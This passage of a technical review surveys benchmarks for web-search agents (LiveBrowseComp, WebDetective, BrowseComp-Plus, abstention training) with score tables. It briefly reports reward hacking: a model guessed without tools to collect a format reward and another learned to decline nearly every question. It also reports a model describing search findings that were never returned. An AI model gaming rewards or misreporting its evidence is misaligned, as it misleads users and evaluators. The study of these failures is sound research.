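- Three people try to solve it using web search, and the question goes if any of them succeeds within 30 minutes.
- Checkers look for older pages that could replace each recent one. If older pages could replace all of them, the question goes.

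A separate group of people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp ones, and took similar amounts of time on both. This suggests that the new questions aren't much harder for someone who has to search for the answer.

### What happened to the scores

Without tools, every model solved fewer than 2% of the LiveBrowseComp questions. The next table compares 11 agents that used the same live search tools on both tests, with scores averaged over four attempts. The last column gives the share of the BrowseComp subset used in the blocked-search experiment that each model solved without tools in at least one of four attempts. Six of the 11 models took part in that experiment.

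| Agent | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop | Solved without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 | – |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 | 22.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 | – |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 | 23.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 | 25.5 |
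| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 | 19.7 |
| GLM-5 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 | 21.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 | 44.5 |

The drops range from 14 to 36 points, a wider range than the 25 to 40 points given in the paper's abstract. The researchers attribute them to agents no longer being able to rely on remembered answers. They also found that LiveBrowseComp has few of the quickly solved questions seen in BrowseComp, where an agent might need only a search or two to confirm a guess.

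Memory probably explains only part of the drop. If it explained all of it, the models that solved the most questions without tools should have fallen furthest. MiniMax M2.5 solved about twice as many that way as the other five models in the last column, but GLM-5.1 fell further and Kimi K2.5 fell almost as far. Developers may also have tuned their agents on questions like those in BrowseComp, and the one search service the researchers used may cover obscure new pages less well than older ones.

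The rankings changed less than the scores. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH. With only 11 agents, that difference is weak evidence that memory had distorted the BrowseComp ranking. The four commercial models took the top four places on LiveBrowseComp and were all in the top five on BrowseComp. The margin of error with 335 questions is about 5 points, so the order of those four is uncertain.

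The test will also become less effective over time. A model trained on text from after spring 2026 may know some of the answers, and because the questions are public, agents could also find copies of them online. The researchers saved the web pages that the answers depend on, which helps others repeat the test but doesn't keep the facts new. Someone would have to write new questions regularly, and the researchers acknowledge that human checking makes each question expensive.

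### Training and testing in invented worlds

Invented facts don't have this problem unless a later model trains on the invented texts. *SynthWorlds* (2025) pairs two collections with the same structure, one about real entities and one in which those entities have invented names. An agent can use its memory only on the real version. The difference between its two scores, called the knowledge advantage, estimates how much memory helped. In the original experiments, a gap remained even when models could retrieve documents.

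Kabra and colleagues used an invented world for training, with 1,000 people in 100 family trees, also linked by friendships. A program writes a short article about each person from templates, including details such as a job and a hobby. It then generates questions with up to seven hops, such as "Who is the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice?" Another program uses the family and friendship records to find every valid answer, whereas the Wikipedia datasets often leave some out.

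The researchers trained four small models on about 55,000 of these questions, using a method based on Search-R1. The models did equally well in a new world of the same size and only slightly worse in one ten times larger, so they hadn't simply memorized the training world. The Qwen models also learned to increase their number of searches roughly in proportion to the number of hops in a question.

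For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on 55,000 real questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The table gives F1 out of 100 for one training run of each kind. FRAMES is a set of 824 real questions with 2 to 15 hops.

| Model and training | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | SynthWorlds, real names | SynthWorlds, invented names | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, untrained | 40.1 | 30.3 | 21.9 | 17.7 | 9.9 | 12.6 |
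| + invented world | 61.5 | 56.0 | 41.0 | 35.9 | 34.8 | 27.6 |
| + real questions | 65.9 | 62.5 | 41.4 | 37.6 | 25.1 | 21.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 44.2 | 29.1 | 24.5 | 23.6 | 15.6 | 16.2 |
| + invented world | 62.2 | 65.0 | 47.1 | 40.3 | 41.8 | 34.9 |
| + real questions | 74.1 | 71.0 | 51.6 | 43.2 | 33.8 | 30.7 |

Training in the invented world more than doubled the 7B model's score on 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 29.1 to 65.0. Two models from other families also improved, Llama 3.2 3B from 11.5 to 37.5 and Phi-4-mini from 21.8 to 42.3. The models can't have learned any relevant facts from the training, since the people in it don't exist. They must have learned something about procedure, but this could include giving short answers in the expected format and always answering the two-option questions that make up 46% of this 2WikiMultiHopQA sample.

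The 7B model's score on SynthWorlds with invented names rose from 15.6 to 41.8, which is the clearest evidence that the models learned to search. The model can't recall those answers from memory, although better formatting could account for some of the gain.

Training on real questions worked better than training in the invented world on all three of the older Wikipedia datasets, but it didn't reduce the models' dependence on memory. The 7B model's knowledge advantage was 8.0 points before training, 9.4 after training on real questions and −1.5 after training in the invented world. A difference of a few points could be chance. Still, the agent trained in the invented world did as well with invented names as with real ones, so invented names alone don't seem to make the questions much harder.

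The untrained model's 8-point advantage also shows that instructions aren't enough to rule out memory, since the prompt instructed every agent to base its final answer only on its search results. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a similar rule, which allows no knowledge beyond common sense. The researchers also selected hard questions, because agents often skipped searching when they could answer from memory.

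Invented worlds stop agents from answering from memory, but their questions can still contain shortcuts. In one version, Kabra and colleagues added personal details to the questions, such as "the friend, whose hobby is reading, of the parent of Alice". A rare detail often let an agent find the right article by pasting the whole question into the search tool. An agent trained on these questions searched for the *Valotte* question word for word, tried five close variants and answered "Too Late for Goodbyes", one of Lennon's own songs. An agent trained only on plain chains looked up the performer first and answered "Hey Jude".

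The agents trained on invented worlds scored higher on FRAMES than those trained on real questions, even though FRAMES is about real facts. Chain length may explain this more than memory does, since the invented questions have up to seven hops and most HotpotQA questions have two. None of these models has more than 7 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the results apply to leading agents.

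### Filtering out questions that models can already answer

It takes less work to keep real questions and remove those that models can answer without searching. GLM-5's developers first remove any training question that a model answers correctly in any of eight attempts without tools. They then drop questions that an early search agent solves in a few steps, and use a verification agent to check the rest for wrong labels and multiple valid answers.

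*Rufus-Air* describes two filters that reduced 36,614 candidate training questions to about 2,200. The first applied the same rule of eight attempts without tools and removed about a quarter of the questions. For the second, the model tried each remaining question eight times with tools. It never solved 15.5% of them and always solved 31.4%. The researchers kept questions with one to three correct attempts, which were hard but evidently solvable. With the training method, a form of GRPO, the model learns nothing from questions it always or never solves.

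The rule of eight attempts is strict enough to remove many questions that a model could answer from memory only occasionally. A model with a 10% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt has a 57% chance of getting it right at least once in eight independent attempts. With a 25% chance on each attempt, the figure is 90%.

It also affects the models used for filtering more than others. Suppose models A and B each remember the answers to 40% of the questions and find half of the rest by searching, so both score 70%. If a tester removes every question that A remembers, and the two models' knowledge is unrelated, A's score falls to 50% while B's stays at 70%, which makes B look like the better searcher. In practice, models know many of the same facts, so the distortion would be smaller. *RECON* (2026), a test of agents' memory over long texts, used three models to remove questions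 that at least two of them could answer without the texts. It warns that those models' closed-book scores on the remaining 1,414 questions are too low because of this filtering.

Filtering changes the mix of questions too. The remaining questions tend to be about obscure subjects, and a higher share of them have wrong reference answers, since a model is unlikely to give a wrong reference answer from memory. Requiring at least one success with tools removes many of the questions with wrong answers. However, keeping questions with one to three successes out of eight may favor ambiguous ones. If a question has three valid answers and the reference lists one, an agent that chooses among them at random will match it in about 2.7 of eight attempts on average.

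Filters also go out of date. MuSiQue's closed-book filter dates from 2021, and GLM-5.1 can now answer more than a third of the full questions with no documents.

### When using memory is reasonable

An immediate correct answer is better for a user who wants to know which song McCartney wrote for Julian Lennon than the same answer after five searches. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers* (2026), a study of when models choose to search, therefore scores a response without a search as neutral if the answer is right and a judge model finds that the stated reason matches the reference explanation. A wrong answer without a search counts against the model.

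During training, rewarding remembered answers teaches a search agent not to search. The *Rufus-Air* team originally gave a small reward for any answer in the right format, but removed it after the model learned to collect it by guessing without tools. The team also requires two successful tool calls, but some remembered answers still get through, so it looks for them in the transcripts.

Answering from memory is riskier when facts change, and the Wikipedia datasets can hide that risk because their reference answers are also old. On the *La La Land* question, a model that remembers the old distributor can get full marks, while an agent that follows the current page gets none.

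## WebDetective: questions that do not reveal the path

An agent can tell from the wording of the *La La Land* question that it should find the film's distributor, then the distributor's founder. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demystifying Deep Search* that such questions test whether an agent can follow a path, not whether it can discover one. Their test, WebDetective, uses short questions that don't mention any steps, and it hides the fact that would directly answer each question.

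### Three ways to ask for the same person

Song and colleagues illustrate the difference with Kane Cornes, a former Australian rules footballer. All three questions in the table have the same answer, Graham Cornes.

| Kind of question | Example | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Path stated | "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" | Look up three relatives in the order given |
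| Target described by clues | Which former footballer presents on the radio station 5AA and is at least 20 years older than his wife, a Labor candidate in 2007? | Find the one person who fits every clue |
| No hints | "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" | Work out which pages could lead to the answer |

The WebDetective paper puts HotpotQA in the first group and BrowseComp, whose questions give many clues about an unnamed target, in the second. The inference questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA fall between the first and third groups, since "maternal grandfather" doesn't mention a mother but still determines the path.

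In WebDetective, the question about Cornes's father has a hidden chain of three facts:

1. Kane Cornes has a brother, Chad Cornes.
2. Chad's stepmother is Nicole Cornes.
3. Nicole's husband is Graham Cornes.

The agent has to find these facts and realize that a stepmother's husband is normally the father and that brothers normally have the same father. Neither inference is certain, because half-brothers can have different fathers.

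### Blocking the direct route

These questions need only one hop on the real Wikipedia, because the researchers began with simple questions whose answer is linked from the starting page. A program removed that link and looked for the shortest remaining path of links between the two pages. It took the sentence containing each link on the path as evidence.

Most of these paths are irrelevant to the question. For example, two relatives might be connected through their universities, which doesn't show how they are related. The researchers therefore tested each question on a language model, Qwen3-235B. The model had to fail with the question alone, succeed with all the evidence, and fail again whenever they removed any single piece.

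About 450 questions passed. Two researchers then checked each one by hand, taking two or three minutes per question, and kept 200. They rejected questions with gaps in the chain, evidence that didn't address the question, or wording that hinted at the path. The final questions have 2 to 6 hops, with a mean of 2.85, and 55% have two.

The agent searches a controlled copy of Wikipedia that hides the names in the chain. The agent can discover each entity only by visiting the previous entity's page, so it has to open Chad's page to learn about Nicole. This prevents it from finding Graham on an unrelated page that mentions both men.

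The removal test shows that Qwen3-235B needed every piece of evidence, but another model might not. In the example, all four people have the surname Cornes and Kane's middle name is Graham, so a model that finds only Nicole's page could make a good guess.

### Separate scores for finding, using and declining

A single accuracy score does not distinguish an agent that never found Chad's page from one that found all the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. WebDetective first checks whether the agent had enough evidence. A fact counts if the agent visited the page that contains it. For each missing fact, the researchers ask the underlying model a direct question, such as who Kane Cornes's brother is, and count the fact if the model answers correctly. An agent that took a different route is also considered to have enough evidence if an LLM judge can answer the question from the pages the agent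 visited.

The paper's longer preprint, *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025), gives the formulas. The first two cover finding evidence:

knowledge score = questions with enough evidence / all questions

search score = knowledge score + efficient correct answers without the full evidence / all questions

An answer is "efficient" if the agent searched but used no more hops than the reference chain. By this definition the search score can't be lower than the knowledge score, but the published figures for DeepSeek-V3.1 are 56.5 for search and 61.5 for knowledge.

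Two more measures use F1, here applied to whole questions instead of words. For declining to answer:

precision = questions declined without enough evidence / all questions declined

recall = questions declined without enough evidence / all questions without enough evidence

For using the evidence:

precision = correct answers with enough evidence / all questions attempted

recall = correct answers with enough evidence / all questions with enough evidence

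In both cases, precision and recall give F1 by the usual formula. A combined score then averages the two F1 scores:

generation score = knowledge score × (declining F1 + evidence-use F1) / 2

Multiplying by the knowledge score stops an agent from doing well by searching little and declining every question. But an agent that found enough evidence for all 200 questions would have nothing to decline, so its declining F1, which the combined score depends on, would be undefined. *AgentHop* (2026), a test built on scientific citations, instead reports retrieval and reasoning as independent scores.

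### Results for 25 models

Each agent could make up to 40 tool calls and work with 32,000 tokens of text. OpenAI's o3-Pro answered the most questions correctly (56.0%), followed by o3 (53.5%) and GPT-5 and Grok-4 (50.5% each). The margin of error is about 7 points, so the order of these four is uncertain. All 25 models tested are now more than a year old.

The table converts the published percentages for seven of the models back into numbers of questions, which makes the separate measures easier to interpret.

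| Model | Correct, out of 200 | Had enough evidence | Of these, correct | Lacked evidence | Of these, declined | Of these, correct anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 112 | 142 | 83 | 58 | 3 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 158 | 88 | 42 | 2 | 13 |
| Grok-4 | 101 | 148 | 84 | 52 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89 | 148 | 75 | 52 | 13 | 14 |
| Qwen3-235B | 43 | 145 | 41 | 55 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40 | 123 | 22 | 77 | 11 | 18 |
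| Doubao 1.6 Flash | 27 | 109 | 18 | 91 | 58 | 9 |

GPT-5 had enough evidence for 158 questions but answered only 88 of them correctly. Qwen3-235B had enough for nearly as many and answered 41 correctly. Song and colleagues conclude that models struggle more with combining evidence than with finding it. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a test of moderation and policy decisions, where agents reached the relevant pages but rarely extracted the decisive evidence.

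The WebDetective figures probably overstate this problem, because the check for missing facts reveals part of the path. The hint-free questions are supposed to test whether a model thinks of looking at Kane's brother while searching for Kane's father. A model that never does so may still know, when asked, that the brother is Chad. WebDetective would then count that fact as evidence the agent had, and its wrong answer as a failure to combine evidence.

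The other half of the table is also hard to interpret. o3-Pro attempted 55 of the questions for which it supposedly lacked evidence and got 29 right, a success rate of 53%, compared with 58% when it had enough evidence. It must often have remembered the answer, guessed well or used a route that the check missed, so its tendency to answer rather than decline was less reckless than its score suggests. Qwen3-235B got only two such questions right, probably because the researchers had used a version of that model to remove questions it could answer from memory or partial evidence.

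Doubao 1.6 Flash had the highest F1 for declining to answer, 54. But it declined 124 questions, including 66 for which it had enough evidence, so its score came from declining often rather than from detecting when evidence was missing.

### How the agents failed

Song and colleagues ran a further test on questions that a model got wrong despite having enough evidence. They gave the model only the useful evidence it had found, without the rest of its search history. If it still failed, they counted this as forgetting, since the model hadn't used facts it could recall when asked separately. If it succeeded, they attributed the original error to the rest of the search history.

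Forgetting was more common than clutter by about 10 points on average, but not for the strongest models. GPT-5's rates were 18% for forgetting and 33% for clutter, and o3-Pro's were 22% and 25%. The published formulas imply that the two rates should add up to 100%. These don't, so the researchers probably calculated them over a larger set of questions.

They also read through the agents' runs and describe four recurring failures, without saying how often each occurred:

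- Stopping early. After a few failed searches, an agent decides that the answer isn't available. One found that Chad was Kane's brother but wouldn't open Chad's page, even when told to keep searching.
- Losing track of evidence, and searching again for people it has already found.
- Going in circles. An agent visits Kane's page and then Chad's, reasons for a while, and goes back to Kane's page.
- Forgetting its instructions. As the text builds up, the agent stops marking its final answer and eventually stops using capital letters.

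### EvidenceLoop

The researchers designed a workflow, EvidenceLoop, to address these failures. In the main test, it ran three copies of an agent in parallel for up to three rounds. After each round, other model calls extracted the useful findings and combined them into a summary for the next round. EvidenceLoop stored every page under an ID number, so an agent could work from a short note such as "Kane has brother Chad" and retrieve the full page when needed. Before giving an answer, an agent had to break it into separate claims and link each to a stored page. A verifier checked the claims and either accepted the answer or explained what was missing.

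With DeepSeek-R1 as the underlying model, EvidenceLoop raised the number of correct answers from 40 to 50. Correct answers backed by enough evidence rose from 22 to 37, while those without enough evidence fell from 18 to 13, as expected of a workflow that checks evidence. But EvidenceLoop declined to answer only 12 questions, compared with 40 for the plain agent. One likely reason is that when every round fails, a final step tries to answer from whatever the agents have collected.

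The gain may come more from the extra attempts than from the memory or the verifier. In a second experiment, with a later version of DeepSeek-R1, EvidenceLoop raised the F1 for using evidence from 16.4 to 25.0. Removing the memory lowered it only to 24.4, and removing the verifier only to 23.5. Memory mattered more for finding evidence, since the search score fell from 71.5 to 63.0 without it. A comparison with several independent runs of the plain agent would show how much the workflow adds beyond the extra attempts.

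### Is a blocked page a fair picture of real search?

Leaving the path out of the question makes the test more realistic, since people who want to know who someone's father is don't usually list the relatives to look up. But blocking the direct route makes it less realistic, because someone searching outside the test would find the answer on Kane Cornes's own page.

The closest real equivalent is an investigation in which the obvious record is missing, such as tracing a family without a birth certificate. The searcher usually knows it is missing and can try many other sources. In WebDetective, the agent doesn't know that the software has hidden a name, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that agents can't tell a masked fact from one they haven't found yet. If several searches fail to find the father of a well-known footballer, giving up is a fairly sensible response.

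The experiment also lacks the most useful control, which is asking the path-stating version of each question in the same masked Wikipedia. If agents easily found the husband of the stepmother of Kane's brother but not Kane's father, the missing hints would explain the difference. Without that comparison, the low scores could partly reflect the masking or the odd routes it creates. For example, one question asks which compilation album contains a Belle and Sebastian song, but its reference chain starts from a novel. *From Simple QA to Deep Research* (2026) has a suitable design for longer research tasks. It presents the same task with hints, without hints and as a bare topic, and scores all three against the same criteria.

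Real questions are often vague as well as short. Huang and Xu (2026) report in *Clarify-Then-Search* that searches drift off course when a question omits the time, place or scope. WebDetective's questions are short but have a single intended answer, so they don't test whether an agent notices when it needs to ask what the user means.

Newer models may also answer blocked questions from memory. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) deleted the answer pages for 300 HotpotQA questions, along with any other passage containing the answer, from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Claude Opus 5.5 still answered 41% correctly and declined only 2%. WebDetective's memory filter used a 2025 model, so a current agent could probably answer some of the benchmark's questions without following the chain.

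### Why search agents rarely decline

The usual Wikipedia tests give zero to an agent that answers "I don't know", the same score as one that invents a name. Training with an exact-match reward does the same, so any guess with a chance of being right is worth more than declining. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, measured the effect by training a 7B model with the Search-R1 method and testing it on questions whose evidence they had deleted. Within 100 training steps, the share of these questions it declined fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%, depending on the run. Even before training, the model was not very good at recognizing when evidence was missing. Every model they tested declined only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was there.

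Part of the problem is that a search tool returns its best matches even when none of them is useful. Chandradevan and colleagues therefore had the tool report that it had found no reliable results. With this change, Qwen3-32B declined 100% of the HotpotQA questions with deleted pages, up from 41%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 80%, also up from 41%. Opus 5.5's share rose only from 2% to 5%, although an instruction in its prompt not to answer without evidence raised it to 20%. Search-R1 declined fewer than 1% either way. In 72% of its wrong answers after such messages, its reasoning described a finding that the search had not returned.

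The researchers knew which pages were missing, but an ordinary search tool doesn't have that information. When they used a simple program to predict failed searches from the ranking scores, Qwen3-8B declined 26% of the questions, compared with 97% when the tool always gave the correct warning.

Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote *HopRefusalBench*, a set of 889 multi-hop questions that cannot be answered because they contain a false premise, ask for something unknown or leave out a necessary detail. The team tested ten models with and without a search tool, counting a refusal as correct only if it identified the right problem. Qwen3.5-397B did best with search, at 42.9%. Nine of the ten models did worse with search than without, including Claude Sonnet 5, which fell from 39.6% to 26.8%.

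Some of that drop comes from the search limit. An agent that used all eight searches without answering failed automatically, which happened on 23% of questions for Claude Sonnet 5 and 55% for Qwen3.6-27B. The limit doesn't explain GPT-5.4's smaller drop, from 28.5% to 25.2%, because that model almost never ran out of searches. GPT-5.4 answered 73% of the questions as if nothing were wrong with them.

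### Training an agent to decline

Rewarding an agent for declining to answer can backfire if the reward is fixed. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, gave a 7B model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for declining. The model learned to decline 99.9% of questions, presumably because a small certain reward was easier to obtain than a correct answer.

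Their alternative, AWA-RL, sets the reward separately for each question. They first estimate p, the model's chance of answering correctly, from its earlier attempts. The basic reward for declining is then:

reward for declining = 1 − p^γ

The researchers call γ the "courage" factor. The reward for answering is p on average, so if γ is 1, declining brings a higher reward whenever p is below 50%. With γ at 0.2, the setting that worked best, declining brings a higher reward only when p is below about 25%. The software also lowers the reward when the model declines more questions than expected across a training batch, and raises it when the model declines fewer.

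The test used 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and an LLM judge. Both versions of the agent first learned from 5,000 example searches. Each cell in the table shows the number of questions for the version without a reward for declining, followed by the number for the version with AWA-RL.

| Dataset | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
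| HotpotQA | 674 → 684 | 3 → 97 | 323 → 219 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 591 → 508 | 30 → 341 | 379 → 151 |
| MuSiQue | 392 → 395 | 3 → 137 | 605 → 468 |

Averaged over the three datasets, precision (the share of attempted answers that were correct) rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly) fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. Zhang and colleagues combine precision and accuracy in another F1 score, which rose by 2.9 points. They report a gain of 5.2 points in their introduction, but the tables support the 2.9-point figure.

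On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the AWA-RL agent gave far fewer wrong answers and about as many correct ones. On 2WikiMultiHopQA it gave 83 fewer correct answers, probably because it declined comparison questions that it could sometimes have guessed correctly. A ranking by accuracy would therefore put it 8 points behind on 2WikiMultiHopQA, even though it also gave 228 fewer wrong answers there.

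## BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus: answers that are hard to find

Every question in the Wikipedia datasets names something that an agent can look up first, such as a film or a person, but BrowseComp questions usually don't. OpenAI released this set of 1,266 questions in April 2025 to test whether agents can find obscure facts on the open web. The question writers picked an answer, then described it with clues that are easy to check against the answer but fit too many other things to help much in a search.

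softwaredoug (2026) quotes an example in *we can learn from this late interaction win*, a blog post about search tools. The question asks for a humorous fictional character who sometimes addresses the audience, got help from selfless ascetics in his backstory, and had a television show between the 1960s and 1980s with fewer than 50 episodes. The answer is Plastic Man. Anyone who already has that name can confirm the clues in a few minutes, but searching for "fewer than 50 episodes" is hopeless.

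According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the writers also checked that neither ChatGPT, with or without browsing, nor an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent could solve the questions.

### Two searches or twenty

The table sets a BrowseComp question beside one from 2WikiMultiHopQA.

| | 2WikiMultiHopQA | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Where was the director of film *Rough Going* born? | Which publication from before June 2023 mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations, and has three authors, one a former assistant professor in West Bengal and another with a PhD? |
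| Answer | New Hyde Park, New York | *The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread* |
| Named starting point | The film | None |
| Pages that support the answer | 2 | 3 |
| Likely searches | 2 | A dozen or more |

The first question takes one search for the film and one for its director. The second doesn't mention bread, so an agent has to guess a food, search for publications about it and look up who wrote the promising ones. If it tries ten foods and then checks two authors for each of two publications, it makes ten searches for foods and four for authors, or 14 in total. GPT-5 averaged about 22 searches per question on BrowseComp-Plus, a fixed-corpus version of the test.

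Some of these clues are very weak, since many authors have a PhD. A question writer who works backwards from an answer also can't easily rule out a second publication that fits the clues. An agent that found such a publication would be marked wrong, just like an agent that named another founder of Summit Entertainment.

Entering the whole question into a search engine hardly ever works. When researchers tried this on BrowseComp-Plus with BM25, a keyword search, the top five results contained on average 1.2% of the needed documents, and the top 1,000 contained 13.7%. The best dense retriever found 14.5% in its top five. On HotpotQA, by contrast, the keyword search from 2018 put 56% of the needed paragraphs in its top ten.

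### Building a fixed corpus for BrowseComp

On the live web, it is hard to tell why one agent beats another, partly because commercial search engines don't disclose how they rank results. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) therefore built *BrowseComp-Plus*, which pairs 830 BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents.

The original dataset had only questions and answers, so the team first had to find the evidence. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question and its answer and told it to find a page supporting each clue. This is much easier than answering the question, just as checking that Plastic Man fits the clues is easier than finding him. o3 still produced nothing usable for 124 questions, and the team couldn't download every cited page for another 137.

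Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the other 1,005 questions, of which 830 passed. They marked the text that supported each clue and judged whether the evidence as a whole was enough to answer the question. If it wasn't, they searched for better pages for at least 20 minutes before giving up.

The team made the collection harder to search by having GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries and adding the pages that Google returned for them. Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, 2.9 of which contain the answer, and 76 distractors. By comparison, 2WikiMultiHopQA questions need two or four pages.

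The collection is still far easier to search than the web, because it is small and always contains the evidence. Chen, Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that using o3 to help choose the pages may favor material that o3 finds easily, and that some documents not labeled as evidence may contain relevant facts.

### Judging the agent and the retriever separately

Because the documents are fixed, researchers can change the agent while keeping the same retriever, or vice versa. The table shows the percentage of answers that an LLM judge accepted in the experiments by Chen, Ma and colleagues. The dense retriever is Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and the last column shows the number of searches per question with that retriever.

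| Agent | No search | Keyword search | Dense retriever | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 0.9 |
| Search-R1 32B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 10.4 | 1.7 |

Compared with keyword search, the dense retriever raised GPT-5's score by 14 points and more than doubled the scores of Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. GPT-5 also made slightly fewer searches per question, 21.7 instead of 23.2.

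GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google, about 10 points below its 70.1% with the dense retriever. Google searches a vastly larger collection, where the evidence may be missing, so this gap doesn't show that the dense retriever is better. The comparison between the dense retriever and keyword search is fair because both searched the same documents.

GPT-4.1 failed almost entirely because it didn't find the right pages or didn't pick them out from the rest. In the main experiments, where each search returned only the first 512 tokens of five documents, it scored 35.4%. Its score rose to 43.6% when it could also open whole documents, and to 93.5% when it received all the evidence documents at the start and didn't have to search.

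WebDetective seemed to show the opposite, but its questions require more inference than BrowseComp's, where an agent that has found the right page mostly has to match facts to clues.

Memory affects BrowseComp scores as well. Chen, Ma and colleagues argued in the first version of their paper that HotpotQA was limited partly because so much of Wikipedia is in models' training data. But GPT-5 answered 26.2% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions without searching, about the same as its closed-book score of 25.0 on MuSiQue, which was scored by the stricter exact match. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 and o3 may have been trained on BrowseComp. Most of the other models scored below 5% without searching, so their BrowseComp-Plus scores are better evidence of how well they search.

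The test also has the agent state its confidence in each answer, which the usual Wikipedia tests don't. Calibration error measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. With the dense retriever, it was 9% for GPT-5 and 55% for GPT-4.1, so a user could use GPT-5's confidence to help judge whether an answer was right, but GPT-4.1's would be of very little help.

### One model, scores 30 points apart

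Later results show that a BrowseComp-Plus score measures the whole system, including both the agent and its retriever. On the official results page, which Tevatron maintains, GPT-5 scores 57.6% with keyword search, 71.7% with the original dense retriever and 74.1% with a commercial one. LightOn's *The Bloated Retriever Era Is Over* (2026) reports 87.6% with Reason-ModernColBERT, a retriever with only 149 million parameters that compares texts token by token instead of reducing each one to a single vector. LightOn's *Agent-ModernColBERT* confirms that this test also used GPT-5 as the agent.

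These figures differ slightly from the ones in the paper because a different judge scored them. *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) explains that the official judge is Qwen3-32B, while Chen, Ma and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for their published table. The same GPT-5 run therefore appears as both 70.1% and 71.7%.

The score can change a lot even when the agent and retriever stay the same. The official page lists two runs of the open model gpt-oss-120B with the same dense retriever. In August 2025 it scored 44.1% with 18 searches per question, and in December it scored 57.0% with 42. The entries don't record what changed. In LightOn's *Deep Research is now Open* (2026), the same model reaches 72.5% with a newer retriever and a tool for opening documents. This is higher than GPT-5's original score, but GPT-5 didn't have the document tool.

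*Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) questions whether agents need a dense retriever, arguing that BM25 is sufficient if it is properly configured and returns enough results. With that set-up, GPT-5.5 scored 83.1%, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5 with the original keyword search. GPT-5.5 is a newer model, so the settings don't account for the whole improvement, but part of the original gap between the retrievers probably came from showing the agent just five short excerpts.

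### The best scores of late 2026

Leading agents now answer more than 90% of BrowseComp questions.

| System | Score | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, team of ten agents | 93.6% | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, four agents | 92.2% | July 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 92.1% | October 2026 |
| LongCat-2.5 | 91.9% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5, one agent | 90.8% | July 2026 |

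Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports the top score, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the two single-agent scores for GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5. LLM Reference's *BrowseComp* page lists the scores for Kimi and LongCat. The score for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra comes from Steel.dev, another site that tracks scores.

With 1,266 questions, the margin of error at these scores is about 1.5 points, so the four single agents are effectively tied. The ten-agent team missed about 80 questions. Some of those may have wrong or ambiguous reference answers, which would leave even less room for improvement.

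These systems also do far more work per question than the agents in most Wikipedia tests. Opus 5 could use up to 10 million tokens, Kimi K3.1 Pro could take up to 500 steps, and LongCat-2.5 had a limit of 1,024 rounds. By comparison, Search-R1 was limited to four actions and 4,096 tokens.

On BrowseComp-Plus, *Question's Gambit* (2026), a paper on the agent's first move, raised GPT-5.5's score from 83.1% to 90.5% with the same keyword search, leaving about 79 of the 830 questions unsolved. The share of answer-containing documents that the searches returned rose from 94.4% to 98.1%, while the share that the agent previewed rose from 72.9% to 85.9%. So the improvement came mainly from getting the agent to look at the right results, which the search was already returning.

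Agents did much worse on LiveBrowseComp's questions about recent events, so high scores on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus don't mean that finding obscure facts is a solved problem.

### Do Wikipedia scores predict BrowseComp scores?

Each cell in the table gives the two agents' scores in the order named. The table matches models across separate studies, so only large differences are meaningful. An ideal comparison would run many agents on both kinds of test with the same tools.

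| Agents | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Harder test |
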